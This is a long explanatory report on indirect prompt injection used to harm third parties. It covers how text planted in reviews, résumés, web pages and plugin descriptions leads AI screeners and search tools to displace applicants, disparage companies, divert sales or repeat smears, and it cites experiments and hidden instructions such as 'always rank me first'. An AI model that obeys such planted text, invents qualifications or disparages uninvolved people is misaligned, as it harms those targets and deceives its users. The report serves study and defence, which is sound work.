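# Indirect prompt injection used to harm third parties

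## How planted text can make an AI system harm someone outside it

In indirect prompt injection, someone places text in material that an AI system will read, such as a web page, product review, email or job application, so that the system follows the text as an instruction even though neither its user nor its operator gave it. Most people who study this work in computer security, and they write mainly about the danger to the system's user, whose assistant might leak private email or spend money without permission. The same method can also harm people who never used the system. A job applicant can plant text in his own résumé that pushes a rival down the shortlist. Text planted by someone else can also make a chatbot disparage a company, lead an agent to take a seller's customer elsewhere, or make a person look like a cheat.

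### One stretch of text

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A company that builds a product on such a model writes standing instructions for it, covering the product's purpose and what it should refuse to do. When somebody uses the product, the software assembles a single input, which reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. In *Explaining prompt injection*, Rijo (2026) lists the usual parts of this input: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, descriptions of the tools the model may call, and then whatever those tools return, including web pages, emails and reviews.

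Labels inside the sequence mark who each part came from, and developers train models to rank the operator's instructions above the user's request and both above outside material. This training makes the right behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compared the problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form on a website. Programmers fixed that by sending the database its commands and data separately, so that it never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because everything it receives is text to continue. David C concluded that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and suggested treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system that an outsider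 can trick into using its powers on his behalf.

To investigate why the labels fail, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate which source the model attributes a passage to. They trained the classifiers on ordinary web text, wrapping the same passages in each of five labels (the operator's instructions, the user, the model's own reasoning, its reply, and tool output) so that the classifiers could learn only from the label. They then tested text written the way users write but labelled as tool output. If the label alone determined how the models treated this text, the classifiers would have estimated a near-zero probability that it was being treated as the user's. For three of the models, the estimate was between 79 and 88 percent.

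How a passage sounded mattered more than its label. Ye and colleagues also saw this in behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the classifiers registered the least confusion to 70 percent where they registered the most. This is a correlation, and other causes may also contribute, but the researchers could measure the confusion before the model produced any words.

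*ASIDE* (2025) proposes a fix that changes the model itself. It rotates the numerical representation of every token that belongs to data, so that a word has one form as an instruction and another as material to work on. In a standard model, the word "delete" enters as the same string of numbers whether the operator or a stranger wrote it.

### A review with a joke in it

Suppose an online shop has instructed its AI assistant to read a product's customer reviews and give shoppers a short, fair summary. A customer who bought a kettle writes an honest review and, for fun, adds a line asking any AI reading the page to finish in rhyme. He needs only the ability to post a review, not a password or technical skill.

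The joke has no effect until a week later, when a shopper asks the assistant about kettles. The software then fetches the reviews, including the joke, and adds them to the input after the shop's instructions. The input now contains a request for a fair summary and a request for a rhyme, with a label showing that the request for a rhyme came from a review. The model may well ignore that request. If it doesn't, it writes a fair summary that ends in a couplet, which puzzles the shopper.

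The planted line could instead tell the assistant to describe a competing kettle as unsafe. It is planted and read in the same way as before, but this time the summary is fluent, on topic and in the shop's own voice. The shopper crosses the other kettle off her list, and its maker loses a sale. A shopper who reads the summary might at least find it odd and check. Even that chance may be missing in an automated pipeline, a chain of steps in which an AI system reads outside material and its output decides or strongly shapes what happens next. For example, the summary could affect the order in which the shop lists its kettles without anyone having to read it.

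Experiments suggest that the second version of the story is realistic. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran shopping agents in a working replica of an online store and planted text only where ordinary reviewers and sellers can already write. The compliance rate, the share of trials in which a model does what the planted text asks, was between 42 and 69 percent, depending on the combination of agent and model. Newer models have since replaced the two tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the figures may not hold for current products.

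### The first systematic account

According to Rijo, a company called Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022, and the programmer Simon Willison proposed the term "prompt injection" that September. At the time, people mostly pictured an attacker typing at the model. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of the indirect form, where the attacker leaves text for the system to find. They built mock applications on OpenAI's models and also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, using pages stored on their own machines so that the public wouldn't come across the planted text.

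Most of the demonstrations by Greshake and colleagues harmed the user, through theft of personal details, fraud, malicious links or a chatbot that stopped working. One gave the user a bad answer and also hurt the reputation of *The New York Times*, which had no part in the conversation. The researchers set out to make Bing Chat withhold material from the newspaper. In one session, the chatbot left the *Times* out of its written summary of the news, though the link still appeared. When asked about the newspaper directly, it answered that the *Times* had a reputation for spreading misinformation. When asked for evidence, it ran searches and cited a Wikipedia article on controversies and the newspaper's own published corrections. The researchers had not scripted this last response.

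They also listed "automated defamation" among the plausible threats, and declined to give an example because of the subject's sensitivity.

### Attacker, operator, user, target

Four roles are enough to describe any of these cases. The attacker plants the text and may be a criminal, a competitor or a job applicant. The operator is the organisation that runs the AI system. The user is the person the system is working for at that moment. The target is a third party who is harmed and has none of the other three roles. In the kettle story, these are the reviewer, the shop, the shopper and the maker of the other kettle. One party can have two of the roles. For example, an employer that screens applications with its own AI tool is both operator and user.

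The usual account of indirect prompt injection treats the user as the victim, so it has no separate role for someone harmed outside the system. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the attack in its catalogue of attacks on AI as one mounted by a third party, and adds that in many cases it harms the system's primary user. Test designers have made the same assumption. For the public competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the organisers wrote 41 scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and several leading AI companies. In every scenario, the harmful action is clearly undesirable from the user's point of view. That rule is sensible if the aim is to protect customers, but it would exclude attacks that harm someone else while leaving the user satisfied, such as one in which a shopper still gets a perfectly good kettle.

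Wang and colleagues sorted their attacks by whether they harm users, sellers or the platform. They point out that earlier tests measured damage against the user's own task, and so did not record the harm to a seller who lost his place. They score separately whether the attacker succeeded and whether the user's task was disrupted. When the attacker succeeds and the task still completes, they call it "stealthy parasitism". This group included manipulation through biased reviews and steering an agent to a particular purchase. Attacks aimed at sellers, however, disrupted the user's task in 35 to 39 percent of runs, about twice the rate for attacks aimed at users.

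The target is poorly placed to discover that planted text harmed him, because he has no contract covering the system involved and no access to its records. A marketplace seller has a contract with the marketplace, but none covering a shopper's personal agent. The target sees only a rejection letter or a month of slow sales, both of which have ordinary explanations. The user and the operator could investigate, but they have little reason to if their own business went smoothly.

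### Four kinds of harm

*Displacement* is harm to someone who loses one of a limited number of places because the attacker promoted himself. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models rank ten applicants for an IT support job. Planted text could move one résumé up the list, which in a strict ranking pushes someone else down. The attacker need not wish the other applicants harm, or even know who they are.

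In *disparagement*, the AI system states or assumes something bad and false about the target, as Bing Chat did about *The New York Times*.

In *framing*, the target is penalised because it appears to have manipulated the AI system. In *The Injection Paradox*, Paeng (2026) found that two Claude models recommended a brand of earbuds less often when a single document about it contained text planted in its favour. Paeng raises the possibility that a competitor could plant text that appears to come from the brand, so that models recommend the brand less often, but does not report anyone doing this.

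*Diversion* harms a target when someone steers an agent and the target's customer, payment or request goes elsewhere as a result. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that when a provider's text about its own product steered a personal assistant, simulated users approved that product more often and the alternatives less often. They argue that a provider may publish what it likes about its product, but that this gives it no authority over someone else's agent.

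These kinds of harm overlap. A planted review that calls a rival kettle unsafe disparages its maker, and if an agent is doing the buying, it also diverts the sale. Displacement is similar to diversion, but the target loses a place in a ranking or selection rather than a transaction that an agent was handling.

### Neighbouring problems

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, and he usually wants to get around the system's restrictions or extract its hidden instructions. He can also harm third parties, for instance by having a chatbot write a smear, but he knows what he asked for. In indirect prompt injection, the user is innocent and passes on the result in good faith. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves a user's own instructions out of its classification of indirect attacks.

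In training data poisoning, an attacker plants text in the material developers use to train a model, which changes the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Indirect prompt injection doesn't change the weights and works only while the planted text is in the model's input. If a shop deletes a review containing planted text, the next summary of its reviews should therefore be unaffected. Systems with a memory are an exception. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated a mock assistant that saved planted text in its notes, and the text took effect again when the assistant read those notes in a later session.

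Indirect prompt injection is hardest to distinguish from a plain false statement. A review that falsely claims a kettle leaks contains no instructions, and an assistant that repeats the claim has done its job with bad information, as a human shop assistant might. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Instruction Override* that the distinction should depend on authority rather than wording. They define planted content as an attack when it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine, and a false claim about a subject within the source's authority as misinformation.

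In their example, a user tells an agent to settle a refund dispute by the platform's order record, which allows $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives a figure of $1,074.99. This counts as injection even though the buyer has given no command, because he is trying to set an amount that only the record can set. If the user had only asked why the buyer said he wanted a refund, a lie in the buyer's stated reason would not count.

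### Three hard cases

A site owner posts a notice telling AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, to stay away. Neither the user nor the operator wrote this instruction. Chang and colleagues stress that the same sentence can be mere content or a legitimate command, depending on the user's task and the system's policy. If the operator's policy is to respect such notices, the operator has in effect given the instruction in advance, and the notice no longer fits the definition of indirect prompt injection. If there is no policy and the system happens to comply, the notice works through the same mechanism that attackers use. But the owner is deciding about his own pages, and no third party loses anything. That would change if the notice also told the system what to report about somebody else.

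Baxi and colleagues classify as injection both "descriptive" text, which merely calls a job candidate excellent, and "instructive" text, which tells the model how to rank him. Applied literally, the authority test would cover far too much, since every résumé tries to influence a decision that belongs to the employer. Zhang and colleagues avoid this in practice by requiring that the user's request either fix the decision or name the record or procedure that settles it. Self-praise is therefore best left outside the definition, though it may harm other applicants as much as an instruction does. One of the two models that Baxi and colleagues tested moved a candidate up about as far for praise as for an instruction.

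The last case is a false review that a model takes at face value. Reviewers are entitled to report their own experience, so a lie about a kettle leaking is misinformation under either definition, however much it harms the kettle's maker and however often AI search repeats it. But if the review falsely states that shop policy bars a certain brand from summaries, it is in effect an instruction, even though it is phrased as a claim, because the assistant would follow it as a rule on a matter that only the shop decides.

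A planted sentence can be both a lie and a made-up rule. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) describe an email that requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The agent should act on that statement if it is true, but if it is false, it works as a forged permission. They wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause, with one email in each pair claiming an authority that the user might never have granted. Two widely available injection detectors could barely tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 where guessing scores 0.5. The detectors saw only the email, which did not show what the user had authorised.

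The distinction between planted instructions and planted false facts still matters in practice because the remedies differ. An operator can try to build a system that ignores instructions in reviews, but a system that summarises reviews has to use the facts in them, and catching a false one usually takes independent evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested attacks on five models with a defence that detects and removes suspicious text. Attacks that stated the desired outcome outright succeeded 2.4 percent of the time, while those that reached the same outcome through a false statement about the current situation succeeded 12.1 percent of the time.

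## Job applicants who lose their place to a manipulated AI screener

Displacement is easiest to study in hiring, where places are limited and someone keeps a list of the applicants. An employer with one vacancy might interview five people and reject the rest, and many employers now use an AI system for the first round of screening. Applicants write the documents that the system reads, so they can easily plant text in them.

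### Ten résumés in one ranking

Baxi and colleagues measured how far a sentence planted in one résumé could move an applicant in a strict ranking of ten for an IT support job. They used a real job advertisement and fictional résumés. They ranked the pool with and without the planted sentence and counted the places the applicant gained. The sentence was either praise or an instruction, and it added no qualification. They ran each configuration for 100 rounds, shuffling the résumés each time.

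In the equal pools, all ten applicants had five years of experience, the minimum for the job. In the unequal pools, half had ten years and half had five. The table gives the average number of places gained and, in brackets, the share of trials in which the applicant rose at all.

| Model | Who plants the text | Praise | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | One of ten equals | 4.2 (86%) | 4.1 (85%) |
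| DeepSeek-V3.2 | A stronger applicant | 1.5 (59%) | 2.0 (79%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | A weaker applicant | 3.0 (41%) | 6.5 (93%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | One of ten equals | 0.6 (7%) | 2.4 (60%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | A stronger applicant | 0.1 (14%) | 1.0 (49%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | A weaker applicant | 0.0 (7%) | 2.6 (46%) |

A gain of 4.2 places is close to the most the experiment allowed. Ten equal applicants start in place 5.5 on average, so one who always finished first would gain 4.5. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the applicant who planted text therefore finished between first and second on average. The gains for stronger applicants are small for a similar reason. If the model ranks by experience, they already hold the first five places and can rise by only two on average.

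The results for the weaker applicants are more worrying. The five weaker applicants can't start lower than eighth on average, so a mean gain of 6.5 places puts them at an average of 1.5 or better. Each has only four equally inexperienced competitors to pass, so most of the rise came at the expense of people with twice the experience. When the planted text was an instruction, DeepSeek-V3.2 normally ranked weaker applicants above stronger ones, so Baxi and colleagues understate that result when they write that this can happen "occasionally".

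The experiment covered only one job and two short pieces of text, and it measured quality only by years of experience. Developers have since released much stronger models than the two it tested. Baxi and colleagues present the results as evidence about when a ranking is vulnerable, and warn against reading them as a general estimate of how far an applicant will move.

### What one applicant's rise costs the others

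Baxi and colleagues counted the manipulator's gains but did not model the other applicants' losses. In a strict ranking of ten applicants, the places always add up to 55, so somebody else must lose every place that one applicant gains.

Suppose an applicant rises from seventh place to third. The people who were third, fourth, fifth and sixth each drop by one, and nobody else moves. If the employer interviews the top five, only the person who was fifth loses an interview. The people who were third and fourth still get one, and the person who was sixth wasn't going to get one.

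The same holds for any cutoff and any distance the manipulator climbs. If one manipulator moves onto the shortlist, exactly one person loses an interview. That person is always whoever held the last place on the shortlist, so the manipulator can't choose his target. If the manipulator was already on the shortlist, or doesn't reach it, nobody loses an interview.

Before the ranking, an applicant who can manipulate the screener lowers every other applicant's chance of an interview. If an employer interviews three of ten equally good applicants, each has a 30 percent chance. If one of them can always make the screener rank him first, the other nine compete for the two remaining interviews, and each one's chance falls to about 22 percent. The employer loses nothing because it still interviews three people who can do the job, so all of the harm falls on the other applicants.

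Some screeners score each résumé separately instead of ranking a pool. Text planted in one résumé then raises only that applicant's score, and another applicant loses an interview later, when someone uses the scores to fill a fixed number of slots. If the employer interviews everyone above a certain score, no one loses an interview, but another applicant could still lose the one available job to the person who planted the text.

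### When most applicants manipulate

Baxi and colleagues also planted text in several résumés at once, running 30 rounds per configuration. In the equal pools, the benefit shrank steadily as more résumés contained planted text. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the share of manipulators who rose in the rankings at all approached zero once about 80 percent of the résumés contained it. The pattern was the same with GPT-4o-mini when the text was an instruction, but praise had little effect on that model however many applicants used it. In the unequal pools, where only the stronger or only the weaker group manipulated, instructions produced large gains when a few weaker applicants used them, but the gains shrank as more of the group did so.

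Arithmetic forces part of this collapse. Suppose *k* of *n* equal applicants plant text and it works perfectly. They take the first *k* places, which average (*k* + 1)/2, having started at an average of (*n* + 1)/2. The most they can gain on average is the difference:

(*n* − *k*)/2

In a pool of ten, the limit is 4.5 places for one manipulator, 2.5 for five, one for eight and none for ten. With eight manipulators, the success rate was near zero, which is lower than the limit alone would explain. This is consistent with Baxi and colleagues' explanation that a sentence no longer sets an applicant apart when nearly every résumé contains it.

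The problem does not necessarily go away when many applicants plant text, because small gains for them can add up to a large loss for the few who abstain. If eight of ten applicants plant text and each gains a quarter of a place, the two honest ones lose a whole place each. An honest applicant who suspects that most of his competitors plant text also has a reason to do it himself, just to keep his place.

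### Hidden text in real résumés

Real applicants seem to be far from that point. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence. It examined 196,682 résumés from the recruiting platform hireEZ. Between July 2024 and November 2025, 83,277 of these passed through a product that matches applicants to jobs. The other 113,405 dated from July 2019 to December 2025 and came from employers' applicant tracking systems, the software companies use to store and sort applications.

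The researchers built two detectors that look for text a computer can extract from a file but a reader would not see. The first finds such text with fixed rules, then uses a language model to judge whether it looks like a deliberate attempt to influence screening. The second uses a model to find differences between images of the pages and the extracted text. The researchers ran both detectors on 62,029 of the résumés and checked samples by hand. In the sample of 100 résumés flagged by both, every flag was correct. In the samples flagged by only one detector, the first was right 60 percent of the time and the second 48 percent. Overall, the researchers estimate that the first detector is right about 86 percent of the résumés it flags and the second about 93 percent. They used the first for the full count because it is far cheaper to run.

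The detectors flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1 percent. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound, which is a little too confident because roughly one flag in seven is wrong. Correcting for that alone brings the share down to 0.9 percent. But the detectors may also have missed some cases. The researchers read only 100 résumés that neither detector had flagged and found nothing hidden, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3 percent of unflagged résumés. At that rate, the detectors would have missed more cases than they found. So 1 percent is a fair central figure, but the true share could be well above it.

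Most of this hidden text contained no instruction. In 90.5 percent of the flagged résumés from the matching product and 95.7 percent of those from the tracking systems, it consisted only of professional content such as lists of skills, copied job requirements or invented experience. That leaves about 94 résumés with an instruction in the first set and 45 in the second, or roughly 140 in all, which is one résumé in 1,400. Duke University's account of the study, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), overstates this number more than tenfold by describing the full 1 percent as containing hidden instructions.

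Hidden keywords can displace other applicants just as hidden instructions can, because when software credits an applicant with skills he lacks, somebody else drops down the list. The practice is older than language models. The researchers found hidden keywords in résumés from 2019, when the likely aim was to get past software that matched words. They suggest that applicants still favour keywords because many screening systems continue to match a résumé's contents against the job's requirements.

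The researchers' figures show that hidden text in résumés peaked and then declined, although they write in their abstract that it has become noticeably more common over the past one to two years. In the tracking-system résumés, the share stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 percent from 2019 to 2023, reached about 1.2 percent in 2024, and was back to 0.67 percent in the second half of 2025. In the matching product, it fell from around 1.5 percent in mid-2024 to about 1 percent in late 2025.

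The number of such résumés in the matching product did keep rising, and Kingery reports a sevenfold increase between July 2024 and November 2025. If their share of all résumés fell by a third over the same period, total volume must have grown about tenfold, so the increase mostly reflects hireEZ's growing business. The share of résumés containing instructions may have risen, however. Instructions appeared in about one in 900 résumés from the matching product and one in 2,500 from the older tracking-system collection, though the two sets differ in more than their dates.

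These rates put most hiring in the range where Baxi and colleagues found manipulation most effective. If résumés with planted instructions are spread evenly, a rate of one in 1,400 gives a job with 100 applicants about a 7 percent chance of attracting at least one, and a job with 500 about a 30 percent chance. An applicant who plants an instruction will therefore usually be the only one in the pool who has.

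The evidence that planted text gets applicants interviews is anecdotal. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues had no record of hiring decisions and, to avoid harming applicants, chose not to test planted text on working systems. In a *New York Times* report, reprinted in The Star as *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a recent graduate said she got one interview from about 60 applications, then six from about 30 after adding hidden text. Chance would not readily produce a difference that large, but she applied at different times with different résumés, and reporters are more likely to hear from people who think a trick worked.

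### Has anyone attacked a named rival?

There is no public case of an applicant telling a screener to reject a named rival. All the examples that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues publish promote the applicant. The closest example in The Star is an instruction to always rank its author first, which implies ranking the other applicants lower but names none of them.

This absence is weaker evidence than it looks, because hireEZ's résumés are confidential, so outsiders can see only the examples the researchers published, and the researchers sorted planted instructions by technique rather than by target. Other work on résumé screening also leaves out rival applicants when it describes the attacker's aim. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) defines that aim as a higher ranking for the attacker. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026), a benchmark and defence for résumé screening, defines it as a better score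 or verdict than the applicant's qualifications deserve.

Still, such attacks are probably rare. An applicant seldom knows who else has applied. If the system evaluates each résumé separately, text in one doesn't affect how it evaluates another. And someone who can get himself ranked first gains nothing more by lowering a particular competitor's rank. The exceptions would be small contests in which the candidates know each other, such as an internal promotion, or cases motivated by a grudge.

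The attack works in a laboratory, at least in a general form. Wirth (2026), in *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, gave two versions of the Qwen 3 30B model a data science vacancy and three invented applicants. The best had a doctorate and relevant experience, while the worst had worked only as a supermarket cashier. With unaltered résumés, both versions chose the best applicant. Wirth then planted text in the cashier's résumé telling the model to select him and portray the others negatively, and both versions did so.

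The standard version credited the cashier with skills that his résumé didn't mention, which a recruiter could have caught by checking it. The version that writes out its reasoning before answering didn't invent any skills. It argued that he would fit in better because he was a native German speaker, and it dismissed the strongest applicant's research as narrow. The employer then receives a written case against a well-qualified applicant, who also loses their place. The study shows that this can happen, but Wirth tested only one model family and didn't measure how often it does.

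### Is it only exaggeration?

A sceptic might reply that applicants have always exaggerated on their résumés, that employers allow for this, and that nobody describes the runner-up as the victim of an attack. Fame Razak, a consultant in London who added hidden praise to his own résumé, told the *New York Times* that if recruiters may use AI to read applications, he should be allowed to write for it.

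The objection has some force where the planted text is only praise, but an instruction is different in kind. GPT-4o-mini moved an applicant up in 7 percent of trials when the planted text praised him and in 60 percent when it gave the model an order. With DeepSeek-V3.2, instructions produced more than twice the gain that praise did for weaker applicants. These differences would be hard to explain if instructions were only a stronger form of boasting.

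Concealment also matters because employers can discount an ordinary boast or ask about it in an interview, but they can't do either with text they don't see. This applies to hidden keywords as much as to hidden instructions, even when every skill listed is real, because the other applicants have limited themselves to what fits on a page that a person will read.

The objection is about how much to blame the manipulator, who may not even have written the hidden text. Kingery reports that some applicants may have used templates without knowing that they contained it. An applicant who drops from fifth place to sixth misses out on an interview whether a rival lied, hid an instruction or unknowingly used a template that contained one.

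### Doesn't a person make the final decision?

Recruiters' more practical defence is that the trick is unlikely to work. In *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?* (Dodds, 2025), the consultant Mike Peditto said he could think of no legitimate tracking system that it would work on, and that a person reviews the résumé afterwards anyway. Max Leaming of the staffing company ManpowerGroup thought the odds of success had been reasonable two years earlier and were now very slim. But recruiters can count only the attempts they catch, and The Star reports that some planted instructions still get through and are discovered only later.

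How well a human reviewer protects applicants depends on what he does with the AI system's output. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States who used generative AI in hiring. Nearly all felt that they made the decisions themselves. Yet one said she moved the 15 percent of applicants approved by an AI agent on to an interview "almost blindly", and that she was still in control because she was the one responsible. Another saw no need to double-check whom her screening tool had filtered out. These interviews show that a recruiter can sincerely report being in charge of a decision that software has largely made. The sample is small, and it came from about 560 people whom the researchers had approached, so it can't show how common it is for recruiters to rely on AI in this way.

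In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose among equally qualified applicants for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured applicants of a particular race. According to HR Dive, participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI advice or neutral advice, and shifted towards the AI's preference when it was moderately biased. The study tested racial bias, not planted text, and Surati and colleagues note that the participants were not human resources professionals. But reviewers may well also adopt an unjustified preference that planted text introduces into a recommendation, particularly if it comes with a fluent argument like the one Wirth's reasoning model wrote for the cashier.

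Even careful review of the shortlist is unlikely to help the displaced applicant. A recruiter who trusts a shortlist of five reads only those five résumés. She may notice that one is weak, or find the hidden text and reject the applicant who put it there, as some recruiters do, but she doesn't see the résumé of the applicant who was pushed down to sixth place. He gets an interview only if she also checks who would have been on the list without the manipulation, or at least fills the empty slot with the next applicant.

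## Products and people disparaged through AI search

Unlike most job applicants, sellers know who their competitors are. Many of their customers now ask what to buy from an AI search tool, which searches the web, reads some of the pages it finds and writes a single reply. An attacker who has put text on one of those pages can try to make the reply include false, negative claims about a competing product or a person.

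An attacker can plant an instruction for the AI system, or publish a believable lie and wait for the system to repeat it. The target suffers the same harm either way, so the practical question is which method works better.

### A fictitious camera on Bing

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) first demonstrated this attack on live search products in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*. In 2024 they put 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news stories on their own domain and planted text on some of them. They then asked the AI search products Bing Copilot and Perplexity for recommendations. The new pages ranked too low for an ordinary search to find, so the requests named the products and the domain. The results therefore show what happens once a system reads a page with planted text, but not how often a shopper's question would lead to one.

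In one test, an invented camera competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended the invented camera 34.0 percent of the time without planted text and 59.4 percent of the time with it. It recommended the real cameras 57.9 percent of the time in both cases. Promoting one product doesn't always displace others, since Bing could recommend several cameras in one answer, unlike a strict ranking of job applicants. The real makers might still lose sales, because a shopper buying one camera has another option to consider.

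When two invented cameras competed, the rival did lose recommendations. Bing always recommended both cameras when neither page contained planted text. When one page did, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other (a caption in the paper says nearly twice). Bing had already been recommending the promoted camera every time, so its advantage came entirely from the other camera's rate falling to roughly half or less. Bing may have treated the real cameras better because their brands were familiar, in which case unknown sellers are most at risk.

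### Discrediting a competitor

Nestaas and colleagues also tested attacks aimed directly at someone else. They didn't want to call any real company dangerous on a live website, so they invented a newspaper, the *Nachmittag Post*, and planted text on another publisher's page to make Bing leave the newspaper out of a news summary. This sometimes worked. In one answer, Bing summarised other publishers' stories and said it couldn't summarise the *Post*'s because of "certain restrictions". A reader would probably assume a technical or legal problem rather than suspect a competitor.

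They also tried the reverse, using an unrelated page to make Bing cite the *Post* and no other newspaper. This worked at most 25 percent of the time, compared with 95 to 100 percent when the planted text was on the promoted product's own page. Text on an unrelated page worked more often on Perplexity than on Bing. In 80 percent of the successful attacks on Bing, the answer didn't mention the page that contained the planted text, so a target who read the answer would have found no clue to the source of the attack.

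The test closest to ordinary use involved the official website of the researchers' own laboratory and the laboratory's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Both already ranked among the top five search results. The researchers planted text on the GitHub page to make AI systems treat that page as the only reliable source, then asked for information about the laboratory without directing the systems to GitHub. The attack succeeded in all five runs on Bing. When Perplexity ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, none of its eight answers cited the official website. When it ran on Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, five of seven answers cited the website, but four of those five did so only to warn that it couldn't be trusted.

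A page can do damage without ranking highly in search results. For a set of popular topics, Nestaas and colleagues found that half of Bing Copilot's searches brought in at least one page from below tenth place. A seller who checks only the first page of ordinary search results would miss such a page. The researchers reported their findings to the affected companies in March 2024, and Microsoft then added protections, so the success rates don't apply to Bing today.

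### What happens when everyone attacks

Disparagement was more than a side effect in Nestaas and colleagues' tests of plugins, which are outside services that a chatbot can call, such as a news feed or a flight search. Each provider writes a description of its plugin, and the model reads these descriptions to choose which plugin to use. The researchers gave models several news plugins named after real broadcasters and a neutral one that combined many sources. They kept all the plugins on their own machines.

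Models chose a plugin more often when its description made wildly exaggerated claims about it or its competitors, including accusations of serious wrongdoing by the other providers. This could work without any instruction to choose the plugin. Merely praising the plugin in its description gave it no advantage. Models selected a manipulated plugin up to 7.2 times as often as other news plugins, and in some cases its selection rate rose from zero to over 90 percent. Users usually can't see why a model chose a plugin, so they would not have seen the accusations either.

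Nestaas and colleagues had Bing and Perplexity choose among four competing products and varied how many of the product pages contained planted text. They report that a seller whose page had none could gain on competitors by adding it, however many of them had already done so. But as more sellers did this, the systems recommended every product less often than when none did. This is a form of the prisoner's dilemma, because each seller has a reason to attack even though all would be better off if none did.

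The size of the collective loss depended on the model. Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything when there were several attacks, which also excluded any honest seller in the results. In the plugin tests, it went back to the neutral plugin or chose none. GPT-4 Turbo rarely chose the neutral plugin, and it chose the competing plugins less often overall when several of them contained attacks.

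The dilemma leaves out penalties and the chance of getting caught, either of which could make restraint the better choice. But it matches how at least one person in the trade describes his customers. China Media Project (2026) quotes a man named Li, whose company sells influence over AI answers, as saying that businesses all hope others will refrain from "AI poisoning", "even as they themselves do it".

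### False claims about an invented man

Attackers don't need to inject an instruction to disparage someone if AI systems will repeat a lie. *Negative GEO experiment* (Sissons, January 2026) tested whether they would repeat lies about a person. Sissons works for Reboot Online, an agency that sells generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of getting clients into AI answers.

Sissons invented a man called Fred Brazeal, checked that neither Google nor several AI models had any information about him, and published false accounts of him on about ten established websites. In these accounts, Sissons accused Brazeal of unethical marketing and mentioned legal action against him. Sissons then used a tracking tool to ask 11 models the same questions about Brazeal several times a day for months.

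Perplexity and ChatGPT began citing the websites after several weeks. Perplexity included the accusations in its description of Brazeal, softened only by phrases such as "is reported as". ChatGPT also mentioned the accusations, but questioned the websites' credibility and noted that no reliable outlet supported the claims. The other nine models never mentioned him.

Those nine may not have found the pages, so they should not be counted as having resisted the lie. Sissons also gives no figures for how often Perplexity repeated the accusations. The contrast between Perplexity and ChatGPT is still informative because both cited the same websites. Sissons concludes that such attacks are possible but hard to carry out at scale, which is a more modest conclusion than one might expect from an agency that sells protection against them.

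### An invented brand and its critics

In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025) tested how AI systems respond to false claims about a company when its own website denies them. He works for Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, including one that tracks what AI systems say about a brand. He created a website for Xarumei, an invented maker of luxury paperweights, and asked eight AI products 56 questions about it. He then added a page of official answers to the website, published three false accounts elsewhere that contradicted the page and one another, and asked the questions again.

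Gemini and Perplexity repeated false details in 37 to 39 percent of their answers. The two versions of ChatGPT did so in under 7 percent and cited the official page in 84 percent. Gemini's earlier answers had expressed doubt that the company existed, but its later answers gave a founder and location without any caveat. Both details came from a false account presented as an investigation. Claude used none of the pages and continued to answer that the brand did not exist.

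Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else* raised three objections to the experiment. Xarumei had no history, customers or press coverage, so an AI system had no reason to treat its website as more official than the other pages. Of the 56 questions, 49 were based on something that wasn't established, such as a defective batch of paperweights. And the official page contained mostly denials and refusals to give details, while the false accounts included the names and numbers needed to answer the questions. On this view, the experiment showed that AI systems favor a page that answers the question, whether or not the answer is true.

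The objections are sound for established brands. But a new company is in much the same position as Xarumei, and real customers do ask leading questions after hearing a rumour. The objections also don't explain why the AI products differed, since ChatGPT faced the same questions and pages as Gemini. A more serious limit for this report is that the experiment measured how readily AI systems repeat falsehoods, many of which, such as a false founder's name or number of staff, wouldn't have damaged the company.

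### Twelve assistants read the same review

Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants* tested whether a web page's author could decide what AI assistants told customers about a product. The question came from a client that had found a page about its product that it did not control. In June 2026, the testers wrote a review page for invented earbuds. The page claimed, without evidence, that the battery stopped holding a charge after about three months, but it also contained a planted instruction to praise the earbuds. The testers gave 12 assistants a link to the page and asked what a buyer should know.

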